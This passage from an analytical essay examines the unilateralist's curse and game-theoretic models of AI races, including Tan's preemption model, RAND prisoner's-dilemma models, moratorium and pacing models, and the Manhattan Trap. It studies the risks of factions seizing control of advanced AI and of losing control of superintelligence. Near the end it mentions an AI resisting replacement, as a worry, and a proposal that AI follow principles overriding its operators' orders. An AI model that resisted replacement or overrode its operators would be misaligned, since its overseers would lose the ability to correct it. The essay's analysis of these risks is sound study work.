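Advocates often focus mostly on showing how terrible the rival would be. This helps their case less than one might expect, because a worse rival makes both holding back and a failed attempt more dangerous. If the rival's control scored −100 instead of −10, the threshold would fall from 0.54 to 0.32. However bad the rival was, the threshold could never fall below 0.3, which is the chance that our attempt fails and lets the rival in.

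Premise 6, that no agreement could stop both sides, also affects the result. If talks could lower q from 0.6 to 0.4, a faction with the 0.54 threshold would do better to talk than to act.

### Mistakes about the rival

The curse applies again because no faction knows q. Suppose the true value of q is 0.1 and an attempt is certain to succeed. Holding back scores −1 and acting scores −2, so everyone should hold back. But if a faction's estimate of q errs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the faction will put q above 0.2 about 16% of the time. If five factions make independent estimates, at least one will do so 58% of the time.

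The percentages match those for a V* of −1 because the truth is again one standard deviation away from the point at which an agent acts. Even if all the factions agree about how good or bad each seizure would be, the one most frightened of the rival decides for everyone. Joseph Rotblat came to think he had made this kind of mistake about Germany.

A faction that took into account the chance of failure and the damage from a contest would be much safer. With a threshold of 0.54, it would act only if its estimate were off by more than four standard deviations, which almost never happens. But a standard deviation of 0.1 is small for a question like whether a foreign government will try to seize control of AI. If it were 0.3, at least one of five factions would pass even the higher threshold about 31% of the time.

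Factions can also misjudge their own chance of success. A faction that estimated this chance at 95% when it was really 70% would act at any q above 0.34 instead of 0.54. The first faction to move will often be one that overestimates both the threat and its own ability to deal with it.

The rational correction works here too, at least among factions that fear the same rival. The most alarmed of the five overestimates q by about 0.12 on average, so if it has no other evidence about the rival, it should act only when its estimate exceeds roughly 0.32, rather than 0.2. If all five did this, the chance of a wrongful seizure would fall from 58% to about 7%.

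For this to work, a faction has to treat the others' restraint as evidence that the danger is smaller than it looks. That is reasonable if the others know as much as it does and could also act. A faction that has secret intelligence, or that alone has enough computing power to act, has some excuse for ignoring their restraint, and most factions could probably find an excuse like that.

In the original model, one agent's mistake does not make the initiative any better for the others, but rivalry can change that. Suppose one of the five factions overestimates q and starts preparing to seize control, and some of the other four regard it as a worse actor than themselves. For them, the chance that a worse actor will take control has now gone up. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it passes the 0.2 threshold even though they have made no mistake.

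The first faction then sees its rivals preparing and concludes that it was right to worry. A faction that wrongly started a race might only ever see evidence that it had been right, whereas a nation that wrongly cooled the planet would have a chance to notice the damage. Rendall and colleagues see a risk of this with China, which they think is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

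### Every faction ranks itself best

The example assumed that our control scores −2 and the rival's −10. The rival has presumably made the same calculation with the scores reversed. If every faction ranks itself best, at most one of them is right, so in a group of five at least four are wrong. These errors all favour the faction that makes them, whereas the random errors in the original model are as likely to be too low as too high.

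A faction could allow for this by estimating the chance that it has the ranking backwards. Suppose it puts that chance at one in four. Its own control then has an expected score of −4 and the rival's −8, so even an attempt certain to succeed is worth making only if q is above 0.5, instead of 0.2. With a 70% chance of success and the other losses unchanged, q has to be above 0.78. If the faction thinks either side is equally likely to be the better one, both score −6, and seizing control is never better than holding back.

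*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes rushing ahead because one trusts only oneself with AGI as a form of the unilateralist's curse. This stretches the original idea, in which it makes no difference who acts. But in both problems, someone who means well acts on a private judgement that others would dispute, and the more such people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

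A ranking of the factions can still be informative, because one faction may really be much safer than the others. The fact that a dictator also thinks well of himself is no evidence against a democracy. A better test of a ranking is whether people outside the contest would agree with it, given the same evidence. An outsider could assess Aschenbrenner's argument that a dictatorship with an obedient robot army could never correct its mistakes, but not a faction's confidence in its own good intentions.

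Some factions may agree about the facts but want different things, and then each could be right by its own standards. A reader commenting on the online post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the curse no longer follows if the agents are not all trying to serve the common good. Two governments that each want to dominate the other have an ordinary conflict of interest, and neither would do much better by correcting its estimates. The curse is still relevant when a faction claims to act for everyone, as advocates of the moral version of premise 3 do.

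The principle of conformity does not necessarily require a faction to give its enemy a vote. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a case in which five nations could each carry out a risky climate project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues see some reason to exclude the fifth from the vote, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own.

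On that reasoning, a democracy could ignore the views of a rival bent on seizing control and still ask whether other democracies thought its plan wise. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the act would affect, which would mean nearly everyone in the world if the act were seizing control of advanced AI.

The 2013 version of the paper notes that conformity could make powerful groups more powerful, as in a cartel of mafia bosses. Any boss can break up the cartel by walking out, and society may be better off if they are quick to do so. Similarly, a few governments or companies that consulted only each other could follow the principle by agreeing by majority vote to take control of AI, even if everyone outside the group opposed the plan.

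### When someone will certainly act

Rivalry does defeat the curse in one case, when q is 1. Holding back then scores −10, because someone worse is certain to take control. Acting scores −5.4, even allowing for possible failure and the harm done by the contest. Small errors in estimating q no longer matter, because an estimate close to 1 is far above every threshold in the table.

Evidence for such a high q, the chance that someone worse seizes control, is hard to find. Advocates can point to plenty of evidence that someone else will build advanced AI, but many builders may never try to seize control with it. So "if we don't build it, someone else will" can be true while q is still low.

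Even when q is 1, it matters which faction wins. Imagine five factions whose control would score −2, −4, −6, −8 and −10. If all of them compete on equal terms, the average result is −6. If the best one stays out, the average is −7, so its entry improves the expected result by 1. The second-best faction's entry improves it by 0.5, the middle one's makes no difference, and the other two make it worse.

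A faction can therefore do some good by competing even if it isn't the best, as long as it is better than the average of the others, weighted by their chances of winning. More than one faction can meet this condition, which is weaker than what most factions claim about themselves. But the gain is small, and a loss of 1 from the contest itself would cancel it. The worst faction will enter for the same reason as the others if it believes it is the best.

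The contest may also favour the wrong factions. Safety work takes time, and Rendall and colleagues warn that those willing to abandon it may reach superintelligence first. Even developers who try to be responsible will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them could decide the outcome.

Suppose that the five factions' chances of winning are in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 to 5, from the best faction to the worst. The average result falls from −6 to about −7.3, and the best faction's entry now improves the average by only about 0.4. That faction could raise its chances by cutting corners, but then its control would no longer score −2.

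The advocates have a good answer if the better factions are also faster for reasons other than neglecting safety. The United States and its allies, for example, control much of the supply of advanced chips. A careful faction can still win if speed comes mainly from chips and money, but it would have to become less careful to win if speed comes from skipping tests.

### Has acting alone mostly done good?

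A different objection is that the mathematical model of the curse is a poor guide to history. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, cites examples including Harriet Tubman; Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. He argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, ranging from loyalty to friends to the threat of prison, and that a principle of conformity would add to it.

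Bostrom and colleagues raise the same objection against themselves. In 2013 they called it embarrassing that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and give up his work on the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. Their example in the 2016 paper is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most of the people who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so.

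The two papers offer several answers. People may remember the successes better than the failures. The 2016 paper gives one clear failure. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Australia, released a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Acting alone may also have helped in the past because people were otherwise far too obedient, and the two biases partly cancelled out. Ellsberg might well have won a vote if it had included the American public as well as officials with security clearance.

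The 2013 version adds that humanity may simply have been lucky. Its gambles over the centuries may not have been independent, because most were bets that science and innovation would turn out well. If they did, nearly all the gambles would have succeeded together, whereas one would not expect luck to last through centuries of independent gambles.

How much this supports the case for seizing control depends on which answer is right. If past success was luck, there is no reason to expect it to continue. If acting alone worked because it made up for too much obedience, it would still be useful wherever people are too obedient. An employee who sees a company hiding a danger may be too obedient. Governments and AI companies competing for the lead seem less likely to be, since they have many reasons to act and few to defer to anyone.

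Hornbein's examples are also a poor match for a seizure of control. Tubman and Schindler helped people escape from those who held power over them, and neither gained the power to rule anyone. Another of his examples, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, is famous for restraint. In 1983 he judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm. Hornbein allows that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, need particular caution, though he thinks well-meaning people who act alone are at most a minor part of the danger there.

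Readers of his post argued about whether AI is different. One thought that acting alone could be good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology has entered a new phase. Another replied that every age could have said the same. That is a fair warning against special pleading, but people could correct most earlier mistakes. A faction with a decisive strategic advantage could stop anyone, including a later dissenter like Galileo or Ellsberg, from correcting its own.

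Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but points out that institutions often deal with the curse already, which helps tell the cases apart. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for testing, even if most rivals would have dropped it, because the later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs can likewise try ideas that most people think worthless, because the market will get rid of the bad ones.

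He thinks the curse matters most where no such checks exist. He names three kinds of case: small risks of extreme harm, areas with too little regulation, and new technologies. He wrote that future AI would fit all three at once. Seizing control adds a further problem, because a faction that succeeded could also remove any checks that did exist.

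## Game models of rivals racing to act first

The worked example gave the rival a fixed probability, q, of seizing control if we hold back. But a real rival acts partly on its guess about what we will do, so q depends on our conduct and on what the rival believes about it. Game theory studies such decisions. Its models of AI races reach different conclusions about whether fear of a shared catastrophe would restrain the racers, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions.

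### How a shared catastrophe drops out of the decision

The most pessimistic model is by David Tan, a finance scholar. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which Tan posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, two states compete to deploy AGI. The model has five quantities:

- V is the economic value of a safe AGI.
- I is the cost of deploying it.
- π is the chance that the deployed AGI is safe.
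- D is the loss that each state suffers if it is not.
- S is the share of V that goes to the state that did not deploy.

The state that deploys first, the leader, can expect

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

The follower pays no cost and gets the smaller share, but an unsafe AGI ruins it just as thoroughly:

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both formulas, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Leading is better once

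V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

The severity of ruin, D, does not affect the point at which the states deploy, because following gives no protection from ruin. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't attack survives. There, a more destructive war deters attack because it makes attacking worse without making waiting worse.

Deployment is worth its own risks only if L is above zero, which requires

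V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1, AGI has an even chance of being safe, and D is 10. The states deploy once V reaches 2, even though deployment is worthwhile only when V is above 12. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D to 20 raises the region's upper end to 22 and leaves its lower end at 2.

Tan's printed condition for the region to exist contains V, which can't be right, since the region is itself a range of values of V. Comparing the two thresholds directly gives

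D > S·I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If the winner takes everything, any D above zero is enough. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, D has to exceed 1 in the example, which is still low for a global catastrophe.

### The saviour premium

The cancellation requires both states to be equally likely to deploy a safe AGI. Suppose instead that a state puts its own chance at π_self and its rival's at π_rival. With S = 0, the advantage of leading becomes

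L − F = π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term, the saviour premium, brings ruin back into the decision as a reason to deploy sooner. Without the premium, a state that thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5 would deploy at a V of 1.67. With it, the threshold falls to 0.83 if D is 5 and to zero if D is 10. At a threshold of zero, the state would deploy an AGI of no economic value just to keep its rival from deploying one. The states that most fear ruin and most trust their own AGI therefore move first.

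Now suppose a state believes it is safer than its rival, but both actually have a chance of 0.5. If it deploys first to stop the rival from doing so, it gives up 1 and exposes the world to the same risk it meant to prevent. If the rival would not have deployed, the first state has created all of the risk. If both states wrongly believe they are safer, both thresholds for deploying fall, and one of them deploys when there is least to gain.

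A state can also lose a real safety advantage by rushing to deploy first. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time according to π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent and λ is the speed of learning. A state that would reach 0.6 by a certain date reaches only 0.5 if it deploys about 24% sooner, which eliminates its advantage over a rival at 0.5.

Under the same formula, a modest state that puts its own chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.6 would wait until V reached 4 if D were 10, or 6 if D were 20. So if both states knew accurately which was safer, fear of ruin would hold back the more dangerous one. Advocates of a democratic lead would want roughly this outcome, but it requires the less safe side to accept that it is less safe.

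### When both sides can wait

Tan compares leading with following. Neither formula describes a world in which nobody deploys, and adding that possibility changes the result a good deal.

In the first example, where D is 10, setting V to 6 puts the states in the middle of the suicide region. Leading then scores −3, following scores −5, and each state scores 0 if both wait. A state that expects its rival to deploy should deploy first, but one that expects its rival to wait should also wait, since leading would lower its score from 0 to −3. Mutual waiting is therefore stable throughout the suicide region, provided each side trusts the other to wait. If the rival waits, deploying scores better than waiting only when V exceeds 12.

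The decision therefore depends on q, the probability that the rival will deploy if we wait. If a state that decides to deploy always gets there first, then with V at 6 and D at 10 it should deploy only if q is above 0.6. The threshold rises to 0.8 with D at 20 and 0.96 with D at 100. A worse catastrophe thus restrains a state that seriously doubts its rival will act, but it has less effect on a would-be saviour. A state that believes it has a safety advantage of 0.6 to 0.5 deploys at any q above 0.28 when D is 10, and its threshold never rises above 0.8, however large D becomes.

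Tan anticipates part of this, saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default and cannot be deterred. That amounts to setting q close to 1, which is premise 2 in its strongest form, so citing the model as evidence that restraint is hopeless assumes most of the conclusion.

Tan's view of "warning shots", limited AI disasters that people hope would frighten the racers into cooperating, rests on the same assumption. He expects them to fail because they raise everyone's estimate of D, which cancels out. They might even speed up the saviours. But an accident that both sides saw could also lead each to expect the other to stop, and in the version with waiting, restraint depends on that expectation.

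### Charging the leader or paying the follower

Tan proposes two remedies, each aimed at a different part of the leader's payoff. One is a liability that falls on the leader alone, so it doesn't cancel out of the leader's decision. In the example, a deposit of 5, lost if the AGI proves unsafe, would raise the deployment threshold from 2 to 7. A planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only above 22, and matching that threshold would take a deposit of 20, or twice D.

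Tan admits that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, so the idea suits disasters that people would survive. The developer would have to hand over the money beforehand, since nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe. In Tan's text, the developer forfeits the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows, but in the formula the developer loses it only if the AGI is unsafe. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose the deposit, a deposit of 10 would be enough.

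The other remedy is a "windfall clause", a promise made in advance to share the profits of AGI, which raises S. With equal shares, nobody gains by being first at any value of V. In the example, giving the follower about 45% moves the threshold to the planner's threshold of 22 and closes the suicide region, because leader and follower both expect zero at that point. Liability does not fully close the region. With a deposit of 20 and a V of 22, the leader still expects to lose 5, but deploys because it would also expect to lose 5 as the follower.

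Prize-sharing has two weaknesses as an answer to preemption arguments. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise to share. Sharing also doesn't reduce the saviour premium. With D at 10 and the same believed safety gap, a state would deploy at any positive V even if it had to give away half the prize, because it isn't racing for the prize.

Tan expects inspections to ease the pressure early in a race, because a state that can see its rival is years away can take its time. Near the end, they could have the opposite effect, since a trailing state that sees its rival about to finish may deploy whatever it has. He would therefore combine inspections with prize-sharing.

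### When a rival's inaction is bad news

*Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) shows how a rival's silence can mean that it is not dangerous, although preemption arguments usually assume that a quiet rival is. The paper's model is about scientists and firms, and a bad investment in it hurts only the investor.

Two players can invest in a project that may be good or bad. Only the first to invest can profit, and only if the project is good. While waiting, either player may discover that the project is bad and quit. If discoveries are private, a player who sees that its rival hasn't invested can't tell whether the rival is still waiting or has quit. This creates a winner's curse, in which a player may get to invest first because its rival has learned that the project is bad. Players therefore collect more evidence of their own before they invest.

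In one numerical example, the project is as likely to be good as bad, and investing costs 0.7 for a possible return of 1. Both players invest at time 0.53 if discoveries are public, but neither invests before time 1.06 if they are private.

The extra caution doesn't improve the decisions. Competition drives players to invest once the expected profit reaches zero, so if the project in this example is bad, someone still invests in it 43% of the time, with or without secrecy. A planner who minded failures more than the players do would want them to wait longer in either case, and would prefer secrecy because it at least causes delay. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policymakers should first soften winner-takes-all competition and then address transparency, which fits with Tan's case for prize-sharing.

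By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory might infer that a capable competitor that stopped short of deploying a system may have found a danger. But in the model, investment is visible at once and the only possible discovery is bad news, so silence can't conceal progress. AI laboratories can hide their progress, so a laboratory that hears nothing from its rival has to judge whether the rival is hiding a failure or a success.

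### Restraint between two states

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams in their model differ in capability, and each can cut safety to improve its chance of winning, which pushes the others to do the same. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, explains the model's measure of "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 for how bad a team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. The 2016 paper also compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's, and found that knowing too much about a rival's progress could make a disaster more likely. Teams in this model can choose only how careful to be, not whether to race.

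*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries choosing between cautious and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still finishes first with probability x, which is below one half.

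Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual caution. If the gain is less than c, mutual caution is stable. The table shows one country's payoffs when A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, numbers chosen here for illustration.

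| Cost of the added danger | Our choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | cautious | 6 | 3 |
| c = 1 | accelerate | 7 | 5 |
| c = 3 | cautious | 6 | 1 |
| c = 3 | accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Against an accelerating rival, we gain 2 by accelerating in both cases, because we face the danger c whatever we do and it cancels out, as in Tan. Against a cautious rival, the danger counts in full, and a c of 3 is enough to deter us from accelerating. The two models imply mostly the same response to a reckless rival but differ on whether we have to be facing one.

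Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI arriving in a random round and AI bringing smaller profits until then. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever accelerates. This threat can sustain mutual caution even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as caution brings higher profits per round than mutual acceleration and AGI is probably still many rounds away. The countries also need a way to detect cheating. The model keeps the chance of AGI per round fixed, but in practice it may rise as research advances. If it did, the threat would no longer deter countries when they were most tempted to accelerate.

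Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, starts from a single-round game in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The competition gets worse when Root adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. In these models, the accumulation of shared dangers, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others, could make cooperation possible.

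### Conditions for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two self-interested states would pause the development of superintelligence. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the AI escapes control, both states lose C, which can be more than 1. A state that races gains speed but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

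The formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a mutual pause is stable if each side trusts the other, and above the higher one, both sides pause even without trust.

| Situation | Mutual pause is stable if C exceeds | Both pause without trust if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Even contest, winner takes all (W = 1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
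| The same as the first row, with W = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, but one state has an 88% chance of winning if both act alike | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A C of 1.6 means that losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. For a state that counts human extinction as a possible result, that is a low threshold. Getting both sides to pause without trust is much harder in an even contest. Roussel and colleagues use the name "Trust" for the wide range of C between 1.6 and 8.9, where each state will pause only if it expects the other to.

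The last row shows that whether a clear lead makes everyone safer, as the advocates claim it does, depends on how much the state that is behind fears losing control. The leader becomes more cautious, and if C is above 1.4 it pauses whatever its rival does. But the laggard sees a chance to overtake a careful leader and keeps racing until C passes 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". Above 3.6 the lead helps, because both states pause and neither has to trust the other.

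The model's assumptions favor pausing. A state that pauses runs no risk of its own and can still win, so if both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence safely. A real moratorium would not guarantee this. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states' perception of C is rising, and cite open letters, American opinion polls and the founding of government AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence of how leaders in Washington or Beijing would weigh the danger against a rival's victory.

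### Pacing among companies

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI and can respond to each other's changes in speed, as real companies do. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but once it goes beyond that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment.

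Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Two cutoffs for the hazard of racing decide the outcome:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. This is the extra profit growth they get by racing together, and it outweighs the danger even for the two of them jointly.
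- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one happens depends on what the firms expect of each other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. This is the growth a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races regardless.

When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too. That small loss is enough to keep the firms trapped in the race, but a slightly higher hazard would free them.

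In this model, a greater danger deters a player from racing even when its rival is determined to race, which contradicts Tan's result. In Tan's model the follower faces the same risk as the leader, so waiting makes it no safer. Here the danger depends on the most advanced system in existence, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger for everyone until its rival catches up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's systems only at deployment, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before the others respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing then lasts only if the delay before they can respond is short enough. Faster safety research and more patient firms both help. The model has no finish line, so a firm that falls behind can catch up later. Anyone who accepts premise 1 in its strongest form will therefore think the model leaves out the main reason to race.

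*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that share the risk of catastrophe and compete for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Each laboratory will accept a month's delay only if it cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas under a common rule for all three, a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. Nearly all of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the contest for leadership. Another 0.5 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds.

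In the model, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would achieve.

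In this model, one laboratory's restraint does some good because its rivals also slow down somewhat, though with a smaller prize they could respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up. But the laboratory that holds back will probably lose the prize, and nothing in the model makes one winner worse for the world than another. The same is true of most of these models, which treat the contest as one between selfish players. Only Tan's saviour premium represents the belief that a rival would handle AI worse.

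The size of the effects in Gan's model depends heavily on the inputs. The 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, since each company gains as much as before from going faster. In the model, if every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. The model does not account for foreign rivals, who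 could read the research too.

### The assumptions that decide the result

| Model | Deciding assumption | Racing follows if | Restraint can last if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | The rival will deploy if we don't | AGI is worth more than a low threshold, however bad ruin would be | The follower shares the prize, or the leader alone pays for unsafe deployment |
| Bobtcheff and colleagues | Only the first to invest can profit | Expected profit reaches zero | It can't, but private bad news delays investment |
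| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | Every team races and chooses only its level of safety | Always; more enmity makes it more dangerous | The model doesn't allow it |
| Abraham and colleagues | A cautious rival may stay cautious | The gain from being first exceeds the shared cost | The shared cost is larger and each side trusts the other, or AGI is distant and cheating is visible |
| Root | Rivals can sabotage or strike each other | Shared dangers count for little | Shared dangers build up |
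| Roussel and colleagues | A state that pauses is safe and can still win | Losing control seems no worse than losing the race | Losing control seems much worse, or the winner's advantage is small |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Firms can respond to each other, and nobody wins for good | The hazard is low, or each firm expects the other to race | The hazard is high enough and hidden progress comes to light quickly |
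| Gan | Arriving early improves the odds of a prize | Each laboratory sets its own speed | One rule binds every laboratory, or all publish their research at once |

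## How a bid for dominance can provoke the rival it is meant to stop

In most of the game models, restraint lasts only if each side expects the other to show it. Theories of international conflict explain how that expectation can break down even when neither side wants a fight. Applied to AI, these theories suggest that a faction preparing to take a decisive lead may raise q, the chance that its rival makes its own bid for dominance, and may also give the rival a reason to attack.

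### Fear of the other side's fear

In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so it responds in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave a classic account in 1978. Suppose a country buys missiles to deter an invasion. Its neighbour cannot tell whether the missiles are for defence or conquest, so it assumes the worst and buys missiles too. The first country sees its neighbour arming and concludes that it was right to arm. Both have spent a great deal and are less safe than before, though neither intended to attack.

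In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues consider how such dangers apply to AI. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the essays. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks AI makes the security dilemma worse. Outsiders can count missiles, but they cannot easily assess the datasets, private code and computing clusters behind progress in AI. Companies also do much of the work, so a rival government may mistake a commercial decision for national policy.

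The same kind of fear can arise in seconds. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the householder knows that the burglar would rather shoot than be shot, which gives the householder a reason to shoot before the burglar panics. The burglar can work that out too, which gives him more reason to panic. Either man may fire only because he expects the other to fire out of fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

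The fear depends on shooting first being an advantage. If each man could survive the first shot and still fire back, both could risk waiting. This is why nuclear strategists value a "secure second strike", meaning that enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate.

In AI, striking first could mean attacking the rival's data centres, or simply starting an all-out programme to build superintelligence. A government that does not want such a programme may still start one because it fears its rival is about to, and the rival may have the same fear.

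### Why the stronger side's promises are hard to believe

War can also happen without any misunderstanding. Because fighting is destructive, both sides could usually do better by settling beforehand. In a 1995 article, the political scientist James Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail to settle is the commitment problem, in which a state about to become dominant cannot credibly promise restraint afterwards.

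In an invented example, two states share something worth 100 a year. A war now would stop the stronger state's AI project and, after the destruction, leave each with 40 a year. Without a war, the stronger state will be dominant from next year and could hold its rival to 5 a year. Both would prefer an even split to war, and the stronger state would promise one, but nothing would make it keep its word. Compensating the rival in advance would not be enough either. If the stronger state handed over the entire 100 this year, the rival would gain 60 compared with fighting, then lose 35 in each later year. By the second year of dominance, the rival would be worse off overall than if it had fought.

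The rival may act even if it does not expect an invasion, because the peace it would otherwise have to accept is bad enough. Openness is less useful here than in a security dilemma, where a country can relax once it sees that its neighbour's missiles are defensive. This is a commitment problem, and a clearer view of the other side's progress may only show the rival how little time it has left to act.

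Aschenbrenner's proposed guarantee of non-interference for China faces this problem. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), an essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney finds it hard to imagine what could hold the United States to such a promise once it was dominant, because ordinary international pressure would no longer work. The promise could be built into the AI, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney suspects that the United States would not want to constrain itself this much. China would also need some way to check the rule, and an AI that resisted replacement would worry anyone concerned about losing control of it.

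Delaney also points out that a dominant United States might leave China alone because crushing it would not be worthwhile. That could well be true, but China could lose its independence if it relied on this and turned out to be wrong.

### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race for AGI assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They grant both assumptions and derive three dangers from them.

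One danger is war between great powers. If superintelligence can defeat a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival has good reason to see a project to build it as a threat to its existence. Since resistance is assumed to be hopeless once the project succeeds, the rival would have to act before then. It might risk a limited attack, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman add that advocates have given China and Russia clear grounds for alarm, such as when Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991".

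Better security does not solve the problem. If spies can steal the work, the rival keeps pace and the lead disappears, and if they cannot, the rival may turn to force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no need to race against it.
- The leader might hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
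- The rival might hold off because it expected to win, but this requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

The comfortable lead that some advocates want could provoke the rival. A two-year lead gives the leader time to be careful, but the rival can also see that it is going to lose.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that it would be worse and more likely if the racers' own assumptions are right. An AI able to defeat every other country's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. To give a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve so quickly that no rival could keep up, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it.

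Even if the winning state kept control of its AI, a few people inside it, perhaps company executives, project leaders or security officials, would hold extraordinary power. AI that could dominate foreign armies would also make it much easier for them to carry out a coup. Democracy would then depend on their competence and goodwill. Katzke and Futerman think the AI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. Working out such principles takes time and public debate, which are hard to have in a race that requires speed and secrecy.

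This third danger undermines premise 3, that the rival's control would be worse than ours. People usually prefer an American victory because America is a liberal democracy, but winning this way could stop it from being one. Amodei's proposed legal limits might prevent that, but only if they were in force before anyone won.

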